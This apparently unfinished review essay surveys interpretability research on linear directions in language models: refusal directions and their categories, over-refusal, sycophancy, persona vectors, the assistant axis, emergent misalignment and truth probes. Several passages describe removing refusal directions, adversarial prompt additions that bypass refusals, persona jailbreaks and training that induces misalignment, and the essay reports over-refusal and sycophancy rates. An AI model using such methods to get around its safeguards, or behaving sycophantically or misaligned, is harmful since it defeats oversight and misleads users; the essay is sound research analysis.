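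They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer they studied. When they trained with this requirement, they found several independent directions. Each one stopped refusals more often than a random direction did, although later ones were weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together worked better than removing one, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference of means.

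They concluded that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. A small example shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose a model refuses whenever two coordinates add up to more than 1.5. Harmful requests produce the activation $(1, 1)$ and harmless ones produce $(0, 1)$, so the difference of means is $(1, 0)$. Removing that direction from a harmful request's activation leaves $(0, 1)$, whose coordinates add up to only 1, so the model answers.

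The direction $(0, 1)$ works equally well. Removing it from a harmful request leaves $(1, 0)$, so the model answers, and adding it to a harmless request gives $(0, 2)$, so the model refuses. Removing either direction leaves the projection on the other unchanged. In a real activation with thousands of other coordinates, the cosine similarity would barely change either. Removing both lowers the total further than removing one, just as in the Gemma experiment. Yet there is only one rule. The second coordinate has the same value for harmful and harmless requests, so the model can't be using it to tell them apart.

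To test whether text could move activations along one of their independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for additions to harmful prompts that would reduce the direction's presence. The modified prompts got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. This shows that inputs can change activations along the direction. But the search was also designed to prevent refusals, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it handles ordinary requests.

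They also trained all of their directions toward the same target responses, which they had produced using the original difference of means. They acknowledge that this may have made it harder to find truly distinct mechanisms. More recently, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) reported multidimensional refusal subspaces in Qwen 3, a reasoning model. How these relate to the subspaces that other methods find is still unclear.

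### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. A question may be missing information, call for an ability the model lacks, or assume the model has a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A difference of means gives a direction for each category of refusal. In Gemma, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Directions from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between categories. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

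Despite these differences, steering along almost any of the directions made the models refuse. When steered strongly enough, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones. Because it refused nearly everything at that strength, this test could hardly have shown differences between the directions.

Results at lower strengths are more informative. With the same moderate push, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless requests, depending on the direction. But the trade-off between correct refusals and over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) was similar across directions. When the direction for crime led Gemma to refuse 66% of harmless requests, it refused 98% of the requests it should refuse. The direction for questions that treat the model as a person needed a harder push to reach the same 66%, at which point Gemma refused 100% of the requests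 it should refuse. The one clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on Qwen's refusal rate.

The choice of direction also affected how refusals were worded. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, all of its refusals of harmful requests cited its own limitations, such as not having a body. With the direction for incomplete requests, it usually responded that it didn't understand. The link between direction and wording was weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the first direction most often produced ordinary safety refusals.

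### What remains after removing the safety direction

Removing a direction revealed larger differences between the categories. Joad and colleagues removed a safety-based direction and tested the models on requests from each category that Gemma had originally refused. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the requests in the four non-safety categories, but at most 15% in any of the others. They put the non-safety refusal rate across the three models at roughly 30% to 50%, although individual results for Llama and Qwen ranged from 11% to 49%. Llama and Qwen may not have originally refused all of these requests, so the Gemma results are the clearest evidence.

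A second experiment is harder to interpret. Removing any one of the 11 category directions from Gemma stopped at most 14% of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while removing a direction built from several categories reportedly stopped 81%. Joad and colleagues infer that the categories share a core that the individual directions miss. But in their appendix they attribute the 81% to a more selective choice of examples, and directions built from a simple mixture of the 11 categories averaged only 46%. Two directions built from differently chosen examples in the same safety dataset stopped 2% and 76% of refusals. When a direction fails to stop other kinds of refusal, the choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the category.

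Mistaken refusals also seem to have different directions from correct ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied mistaken refusals of requests such as analyzing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" In a Llama model, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests, and it varied between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. Removing the harmful-request direction prevented more correct refusals than mistaken ones. In Gemma, Joad and colleagues found a similarity of only about 0.10 between the two kinds of refusal.

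A model can also refuse harmless questions because it has been instructed to decline everything. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared these refusals with safety refusals by steering a Llama and a Qwen model with one to five directions at a time. For safety refusals, one direction was enough and more added little. For refusals in general, even five directions didn't give reliable control. Control over safety refusals therefore doesn't automatically extend to other kinds. The result doesn't prove that refusal in general needs more than five dimensions, because Wang and colleagues chose the directions with standard methods and a different set might have worked.

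### One control with several inputs

These results are compatible if a model separately represents different reasons for refusing but combines them to determine whether it refuses. Suppose one coordinate represents harm, a second represents requests the model can't carry out, and a third represents unclear requests. The model refuses if the three coordinates add up to more than 0.5.

An ordinary request has the activation $(0, 0, 0)$, a harmful one $(1, 0, 0)$, and an unclear one $(0, 0, 1)$. The directions for the three reasons are perpendicular, yet adding any of them to an ordinary request makes the model refuse. Any combination with positive weights also works if the push is strong enough, so the refusal directions form a three-dimensional cone. Removing the harm direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests but doesn't affect its response to unclear ones. If later layers base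 the wording on the largest coordinate, each direction also produces its own style of refusal.

On this account, Arditi and colleagues were right that one direction could control refusals of harmful requests, but that direction doesn't capture refusal as a whole, as later researchers argued. The real categories are less separate than those in the example. Removing the safety direction from Gemma stopped more than half of its non-safety refusals, so the representations probably overlap or share a component. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to harm and reaches a similar conclusion, describing refusal as a shared commitment that the model then specifies in different ways.

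### A shared mechanism or a common endpoint?

Similar effects from steering don't prove that the model combines its reasons in this way. It could have three separate mechanisms that all end in "I'm sorry", and steering along any of the three directions would still cause refusals.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in Gemma 2 9B. They compared harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. Removing features associated with harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing features associated with questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. However, most of the lost refusals became evasive replies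 that did not reveal the information.

In another experiment, they added a harmful-request direction while the model was already refusing questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but safety-related words and phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size didn't cause an increase. A direction can therefore change the wording of a model's refusals with little effect on how often it refuses.

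Khindkar and Povarova favor two separate circuits because the two sets of features had their effects at different depths in the network. But two detectors could operate at different depths and still feed the same refusal mechanism. Late in the network, removing the features for harmful requests also weakened refusals of questions about the model, which fits a shared final stage at least as well. The removal experiments also used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category.

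Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha have stronger evidence of a shared mechanism for safety refusals. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), they compared a difference-of-means vector with two trained steering vectors in a Gemma and a Llama model. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they traced which connections between the model's components carried its effect, and about 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of it.

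The three sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more. They were also largely interchangeable, since a vector kept most of its effect when it could act only through the connections found for another. With a random set of connections twice as large, it kept less than 10%. This shows that the vectors' effects travel through much the same parts of the network, which is a much stronger result than similar responses alone.

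However, all three vectors were for refusing harmful requests, and Cheng and colleagues added them at the same layer within each model. They traced the effects of adding these vectors, so an unsteered model might produce refusals through a different process. Repeating the experiment with the directions for refusing incomplete or impossible requests would show whether those refusals use the same connections or are only worded similarly.

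## Do sycophancy, character traits and misalignment each have one direction?

Most refusals look alike, even though models refuse for many reasons. Sycophancy varies more, from accepting a user's mistake to excessively praising a user's question. "Evil" and "misaligned" cover an even wider range of behavior. A researcher can average examples of any of these into a single vector, and steering with it may work, but that doesn't show that the model represents the examples as one kind of thing.

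### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compared three behaviors. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim when the model knows the right answer, while genuine agreement means repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, with phrases such as "You are brilliant".

Vennemeyer and colleagues used nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple facts, such as which country a city is in. In a typical example, the user claims that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For each behavior, they computed the difference of means between the responses that showed it and all the others.

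In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with both at every layer.

They then steered three models along each direction. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change across layers in the rate of the steered behavior, followed by the largest change in either of the other two behaviors.

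| Steered behavior | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

Each behavior can therefore change with little effect on the others. It doesn't follow that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own, because two more general signals could produce the same results. Suppose one coordinate is 1 if the response agrees with the user and −1 if it disagrees, and another is 1 if the response is true and −1 if it is false. Sycophantic agreement is then at $(1, -1)$, genuine agreement at $(1, 1)$, and the two kinds of disagreement at $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$. If all four are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives:

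$$m_{\text{sycophantic}} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}, -\tfrac{4}{3}\right), \qquad m_{\text{genuine}} = \left(\tfrac{4}{3}, \tfrac{4}{3}\right)$$

These two directions are perpendicular, although nothing in the example represents sycophancy. If early layers represent agreement but not yet truth, only the first coordinate, agreement, remains, and the two directions coincide, as they nearly do in Qwen.

The example also reproduces the selective steering. Adding $(1, -1)$ pushes the model toward agreement and toward falsehood. Both pushes favor repeating the user's claim when it is wrong, but they cancel when it is right, so genuine agreement stays the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues say the relation between sycophantic agreement and honesty is still an open question.

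The separation between sycophantic and genuine agreement was less clear in conversations where users pressed a false belief over several turns. Steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither direction affected praise. The separation between agreement and praise is better supported, although the only direct tests of praise steering used artificial examples.

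Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" with one vector, which is possible even if agreement and praise are separate. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a difference of means overlaps with every behavior the examples mix together. Adding it can therefore increase both agreement and praise.

### Three motives for giving in

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead. In three separate prompts, they told Gemma-2-9B to play someone who agrees with others out of warmth, to win approval, or to avoid conflict. A fourth prompt described a balanced, honest person. Under each prompt, the model responded to 948 situations, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report.

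Linear probes identified the motive perfectly from layer 14 onward. A language model given only the responses chose correctly among five personas, including an extra one that resisted flattery, 57.8% of the time. The probes had an easier task because each motive had its own fixed prompt, and they only had to detect which prompt the model had read. Without the persona prompts, probes still reached 96.7%, but the situations differed by motive. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their wording could explain the separation.

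To see what the motives had in common, Jain and colleagues subtracted the activation under the honest prompt from the activation under each sycophantic prompt for the same situation. The average differences for warmth and conflict avoidance had a cosine similarity of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for warmth and approval and 0.63 for approval and conflict avoidance. The researchers describe a dominant direction that all three motives share and that accounts for about 40% of the variance in the differences.

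Some of this similarity comes from subtracting the same baseline each time. If the four average activations were all equally far apart, the baseline and any two of the others would form an equilateral triangle. The differences from the baseline would then be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, even if the three motives had nothing in common. The measured similarities are higher than that, so there is probably a real shared component, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw similarities. A shared component is also expected, because all three prompts tell the model to give in.

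### Sufficient but not necessary

Jain and colleagues tested whether these directions control the behavior by adding them to neutral runs and removing them from sycophantic ones. For the additions, they used one fixed vector per motive, which was the part of the average difference at layer 18 that lay along that motive's eight main axes. Adding it recovered 0.98 of the full behavioral shift for approval, 0.86 for warmth and 0.40 for conflict avoidance. The result for approval was fairly consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard deviations for the other two were about 2.3, so those averages poorly predict the result in any particular situation.

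For the removals, they deleted 32 directions at layer 22 and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved. If $D$ is the size of that movement, their score for necessity is:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{D_{\text{motive}} - D_{\text{random}}}{D_{\text{layer}} - D_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{random}}$ comes from removing 32 random directions and $D_{\text{layer}}$ from setting the layer's whole output to zero. The scores were 0.063 for warmth, 0.012 for conflict avoidance and 0.008 for approval.

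Adding the directions shows that they are sufficient, at least for approval, but removing them shows that they aren't necessary. Both can be true because the two tests start from different prompts. In a neutral run, the added vector supplies information the prompt lacks. In a sycophantic run, the prompt still describes the persona, and Jain and colleagues removed the directions only at the last token, so later attention heads could read the description again from earlier tokens.

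But 0.98 and 0.063 aren't on the same scale. A necessity of 0.063 means that removing the directions had about 6% of the effect of wiping out an entire layer, not that sycophancy fell by 6%. Wiping out a layer disrupts much more of the model's behavior than sycophancy. The two results also came from different layers and different numbers of directions. A direct comparison would remove the vectors that worked and count how often the model still gave in. Jain and colleagues haven't yet shown that their directions can turn one motive into another.

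### Is sycophancy a kind of lying?

The directions for sycophancy and truthfulness seem to be only partly opposed, even though a sycophantic model says something false. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied cases where a model answers correctly and then abandons the answer after the user expresses doubt. They trained a linear probe for this behavior on each attention head in Gemma-3-4B and compared these probes with probes for truthfulness. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, where exactly opposite directions would give −1, and about a third of the 32 best heads for each property were the same.

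Steering along the truthful direction made the model more accurate but barely changed how often it abandoned a correct answer. Steering against the sycophancy direction lowered that rate from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in a small Llama model. The steering had to be applied in the attention heads. A probe in Gemma's residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering along its direction didn't lower the rate, which was 41.2%.

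In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that sycophancy and lying are much more closely connected. Pandey ranked attention heads in twelve models by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions, then by how differently they responded to true and false statements. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were on both lists, compared with about one shared head expected by chance. The directions for the two tasks had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81.

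Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the models detect the user's mistake but still agree with the user.

Both of Pandey's contrasts compare false claims with true ones, so the resulting directions should overlap somewhat. The "sycophancy direction" represents whether the user is wrong, rather than whether the model gives in. Removing it therefore made models *more* sycophantic. In Gemma-2-27B, agreement with wrong users rose from 10.5% to 100%. This is strong evidence that the models use this direction to resist users' mistakes, so subtracting it would be a bad way to prevent sycophancy.

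The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. A sycophancy direction that points slightly away from truth also points slightly toward falsehood, as Pandey's results would suggest. Genadi and colleagues separated responses where the model gave in from those where it held firm, so a weaker link is unsurprising. They also found their directions with probes rather than differences of means.

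Pandey also found that for contested opinions, where neither side is factually wrong, the agreement direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors, with a similarity below 0.14 in absolute value. Many of the same attention heads were involved in both, but they wrote different information.

Training can also change the behavior without removing the signal. Between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which differ only in their later training, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. At this size the heads are sufficient but not individually necessary, since replacing their outputs with averages had no reliable effect.

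### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which extend the same method to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes the method and applies it to 53 traits. A description of the trait is used to write two instructions, one to show the trait and one to avoid it, and the model answers questions under each. The activations for each response are averaged over all its words, and the vector is the difference between the mean for responses under the first instruction and the mean for those under the second.

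Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, and had a language model score each trait from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering raised its score by at most 10 points. A steerable trait started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. An intractable trait started low and stayed low when steered, or produced no usable vector.

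| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

Sycophancy, exaggeration and sarcasm were easy to increase. Empathy and trustworthiness fell into the "natural" category in both models, which doesn't show whether a trait has a direction. Zeng and colleagues only steered upward, and a trait that already scores 95 has almost no room to rise. Subtracting the vectors would be a better test.

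A vector for a trait may exist even when an attempt to find it fails. When told to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused, which left no examples to average into a vector. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still produced the trait in the original, although some refusals appeared in its written reasoning.

The vectors also don't act independently. In Qwen, Zeng and colleagues steered all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, applying both vectors at full strength, and some pairs of steerable traits suppressed each other. Part of this may be general damage, since two vectors together usually disturb the activation more than one does, but the traits may also overlap. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of only about 0.09 between vectors for five broad personality traits in a Llama model. But an average near zero can include strongly related pairs, and *PERSONA* (2026)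 found similarities of 0.75 between calm and dependable and −0.71 between calm and careless. Steering a model to be calm may therefore also make it sound dependable.

A persona vector can affect what a model writes differently from how it acts. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied these vectors to models playing strategic games and found that ratings of the models' writing sometimes diverged from their choices, especially for forgiveness.

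### The assistant axis

Another question is whether a single direction organizes the many character traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model wrote 1,200 responses per role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the responses that fit the role to get a vector for that role. They then looked for the axes along which these vectors varied most.

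The main axis was very similar in all three models. Reviewers, analysts and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and wanderers were at the other. The model's default assistant character was close to the professional end of this axis but near the middle of the others. Lu and colleagues define the assistant axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all roles. Its cosine similarity with the main axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

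Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made persona-based jailbreaks much less effective.

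Models also drift along the axis without any steering. In simulated conversations they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code, but moved away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection on the axis $v$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $\tau$ is 2, this adds $1.5v$ when the projection is 0.5 and nothing when it is already above 2. Applying it across 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four capability tests.

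The axis measures how far a model is from its default, but not which character it has moved toward. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across roles, position on the axis correlated only moderately with harmful answers later in the conversation (0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value). Depending on the model, it took 4 to 19 dimensions to describe 70% of the variation between roles.

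Much of the axis seems to come from ordinary text. Lu and colleagues took axes from two assistant models and used them to steer earlier versions that hadn't yet been trained as assistants. Steering made these versions more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants when completing sentences about their job. At least for this axis, later training seems to reuse an existing direction and then add associations such as being an AI.

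### Do misaligned models share a direction?

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets developed similar misalignment directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. This suggested that many kinds of harmful training lead to one general form of misalignment.

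Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the result depends on which datasets are compared. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B on a wider selection of datasets, and rewrote some of them in a different format with the same content. For instance, one dataset expressed odd tastes in music and art in conversation, and the rewritten version expressed them as the output of short programs.

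| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd tastes | 0.80 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice, as conversation and as code | 0.46 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and odd tastes as code | −0.12 |

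The directions from bad medical advice and odd tastes in music were more alike than those from the same medical advice in two formats, even though the two topics have little in common. The similarity that Soligo and colleagues found may therefore be due in large part to format. Noise could also have lowered the similarities for code, because changing the format roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers, leaving fewer examples to average.

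A removal experiment showed that the directions weren't interchangeable. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The two directions are nearly perpendicular, so removing the code direction should leave the medical one almost intact, which makes the increase hard to explain. The code direction may help restrain harmful answers, or removing it may disturb the model more generally. Removing random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

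Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that resemble the training data. Before training, they measured how far the activation for each of 822 test prompts was from the average for the training prompts. After training, closer prompts got more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The correlations used averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the answers to a single prompt are probably less predictable.

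They also reject the idea that the models have adopted a general evil persona, because telling a model to be evil usually didn't produce this pattern. Olmo was an exception, with correlations of −0.66 when told to be evil and −0.65 after training on insecure code. The persona explanation may therefore fit some models better than others.

Other work raises doubts about measuring emergent misalignment at all. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found that it was sensitive to superficial features of the data. Reversing it looked much harder once they controlled for response length. Internal changes that earlier researchers had linked to misalignment also didn't consistently track it.

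### What makes a trait split

A trait is more likely to split into several directions when its parts can occur separately and the examples include cases where they do. Vennemeyer and colleagues' data, for instance, included praise with both true and false answers. If every sycophantic example contains both praise and agreement, no measurement on those examples can separate the two. Persona vectors often start from examples like these, because an instruction to be sycophantic can produce flattery and false agreement in the same response. A single vector that raises a sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents sycophancy as a single thing.

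Comparing different characters or motives with the same default makes them more likely to appear to share a single direction. This makes the assistant axis useful, since a developer may want to know that a model has departed from its usual character before knowing which character it has adopted. Jain and colleagues' three motives also look alike partly because they all differ from the same honest baseline. Comparing characters or motives directly with one another is a better way to find how they differ.

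Misalignment includes many behaviors, which may not all share one direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behavior across 8 open models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. If removing a direction lowers the overall rate, a developer still has to check each behavior separately, because some may have stayed the same or got worse.

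## Does a direction keep its meaning when the context changes?

A direction can stop working when only the surrounding text changes and the behavior stays the same. Truth is a good case for studying this because a claim such as "Sound can travel through a vacuum" is false in both a physics lesson and a role-play. If the claim's projection on a truth direction differs between the two, the cause must be the model or the choice of direction.

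### Statements about cities

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They concluded from probes and interventions that sufficiently large models linearly represent whether such a statement is true. They also reported that a version of the difference of means identified truth directions better than other linear probes.

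In 2024, Levinstein and Herrmann took classifiers that an earlier study had trained to detect true statements and tested them on statements containing "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy fell by roughly 20%. Levinstein and Herrmann doubted that such classifiers detect a model's beliefs, since they might instead detect something that accompanies truth in the training sentences.

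Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered a geometric account of the negation problem the same year, in which truth occupies two dimensions. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the activation is roughly:

$$h = t\,g + t\,p\,s$$

Suppose the general truth direction is $g = (1, 0)$ and the direction that reverses under negation is $s = (0, 2)$. Affirmative statements are then at $(1, 2)$ if true and $(-1, -2)$ if false, so a difference-of-means probe trained on them points along $(1, 2)$. But negated statements are at $(1, -2)$ if true and $(-1, 2)$ if false. Their dot products with $(1, 2)$ are −3 and +3, so the probe gets every negated statement backward. Training on both kinds of statement gives $(1, 0)$, which works for both.

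In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured the two parts layer by layer in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one about 10%. As the example predicts, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%. In later layers the general direction dominated, and probes trained on affirmative statements transferred well to negated ones. The two-dimensional structure therefore looks like a stage in the model's computation, and part of the negation problem came from reading the wrong layer.

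### One truth direction or many?

Other failures don't go away in later layers. Azizian and colleagues trained probes to tell whether Qwen 2.5 7B's answers on seven datasets were correct. Probes trained on one set of trivia questions worked well on other trivia sets but poorly on biology and mathematics. Training on six of the datasets didn't produce a good probe for the seventh.

Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues describe them as nearly orthogonal, but this overstates the separation, because random directions in 3,584 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.05. The task also differs from Marks and Tegmark's. A probe for correct answers may depend partly on the model's confidence, which the model could represent differently for trivia and for a long calculation.

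How well a truth probe works also depends on how difficult a statement is to check. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of single facts almost perfectly from early or middle layers. For arithmetic, and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities, they could read it only from later layers. Probes also transferred less well as statements took more steps to check. Telling the model to assess correctness changed the probes' directions and sometimes helped them transfer between factual tasks.

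However, training a probe on the task at hand isn't always better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple factual statements were generally better at judging answers to MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, than probes trained on MMLU itself.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that general and specialized truth directions coexist. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Yet one probe trained on all the data did about as well on each kind as the best specialized probe.

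Failed transfer is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction. In the negation example, $(1, 2)$ works only for affirmative statements and $(1, -2)$ only for negated ones, but $(1, 0)$ works for both. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* describes a method that splits a concept into one direction shared across contexts and others specific to each context.

Ying and colleagues could predict transfer from geometry, but only after replacing ordinary cosine similarity with a version that uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

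$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top} \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top} \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

This formula explained 98% of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The 98% is less surprising given that the formula calculates the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test examples. The probe trained on that kind of example is nearly perfect, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also do well. Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still give the same scores if they differ along axes on which the activations barely vary.

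General directions were worse for steering than specialized ones. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, steering along specialized directions raised the log odds of the right answer against a wrong one by 0.05 on average, while steering along general directions lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, and testing only factual questions favors directions from factual data.

Later training also seems to make models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

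*Context Matters* (Agarwal, Navani and Barez, 2025) examines how well probing and steering generalize across scenarios for other behaviors. Lee and colleagues list the study as evidence that hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness have linear representations in a Qwen and a Llama model. However, a behavior can be represented linearly in each scenario without having the same direction in all of them.

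### Opposite day

The comparisons so far change the statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the questions the same and changed the text before them, mainly testing Google's Gemma 3 27B. All the questions were yes-or-no, and each answer was correct half the time. General questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. Others concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

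They gave the model each question with both possible answers in turn and recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No". This shows how the activations differ between right and wrong answers, including answers the model wouldn't have given. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the general questions and kept the rest for testing. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's log odds that answer $a$ to question $q$ is factual, and $a^{+}$ and $a^{-}$ are the right and wrong answers, the margin score is:

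$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it subtracts 3. If a conversation lowers both original scores by 4, the question still adds 3, because the margin doesn't change when both scores shift equally. Such a shift could still cause errors in a monitor that uses a fixed cutoff.

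In the simplest test, a user said it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. In the prepared replies, the assistant complied, for instance by agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun. The instruction alone made right and wrong answers to new science questions much harder to separate. After two examples, the margin was negative, meaning that wrong answers fell on the "factual" side. A direction for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals occurred in Qwen3 14B too.

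Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day, as it should have. The simplest reading is that the probe detected the answer the model is supposed to give, which usually matches the truth.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on the general questions both with and without the opposite-day prompt, labeling answers by whether they were actually true. A direction that only tracked which answer the prompt called for would misclassify the opposite-day examples. They used this more robust direction in their main experiments.

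### Conversations that reverse the answers

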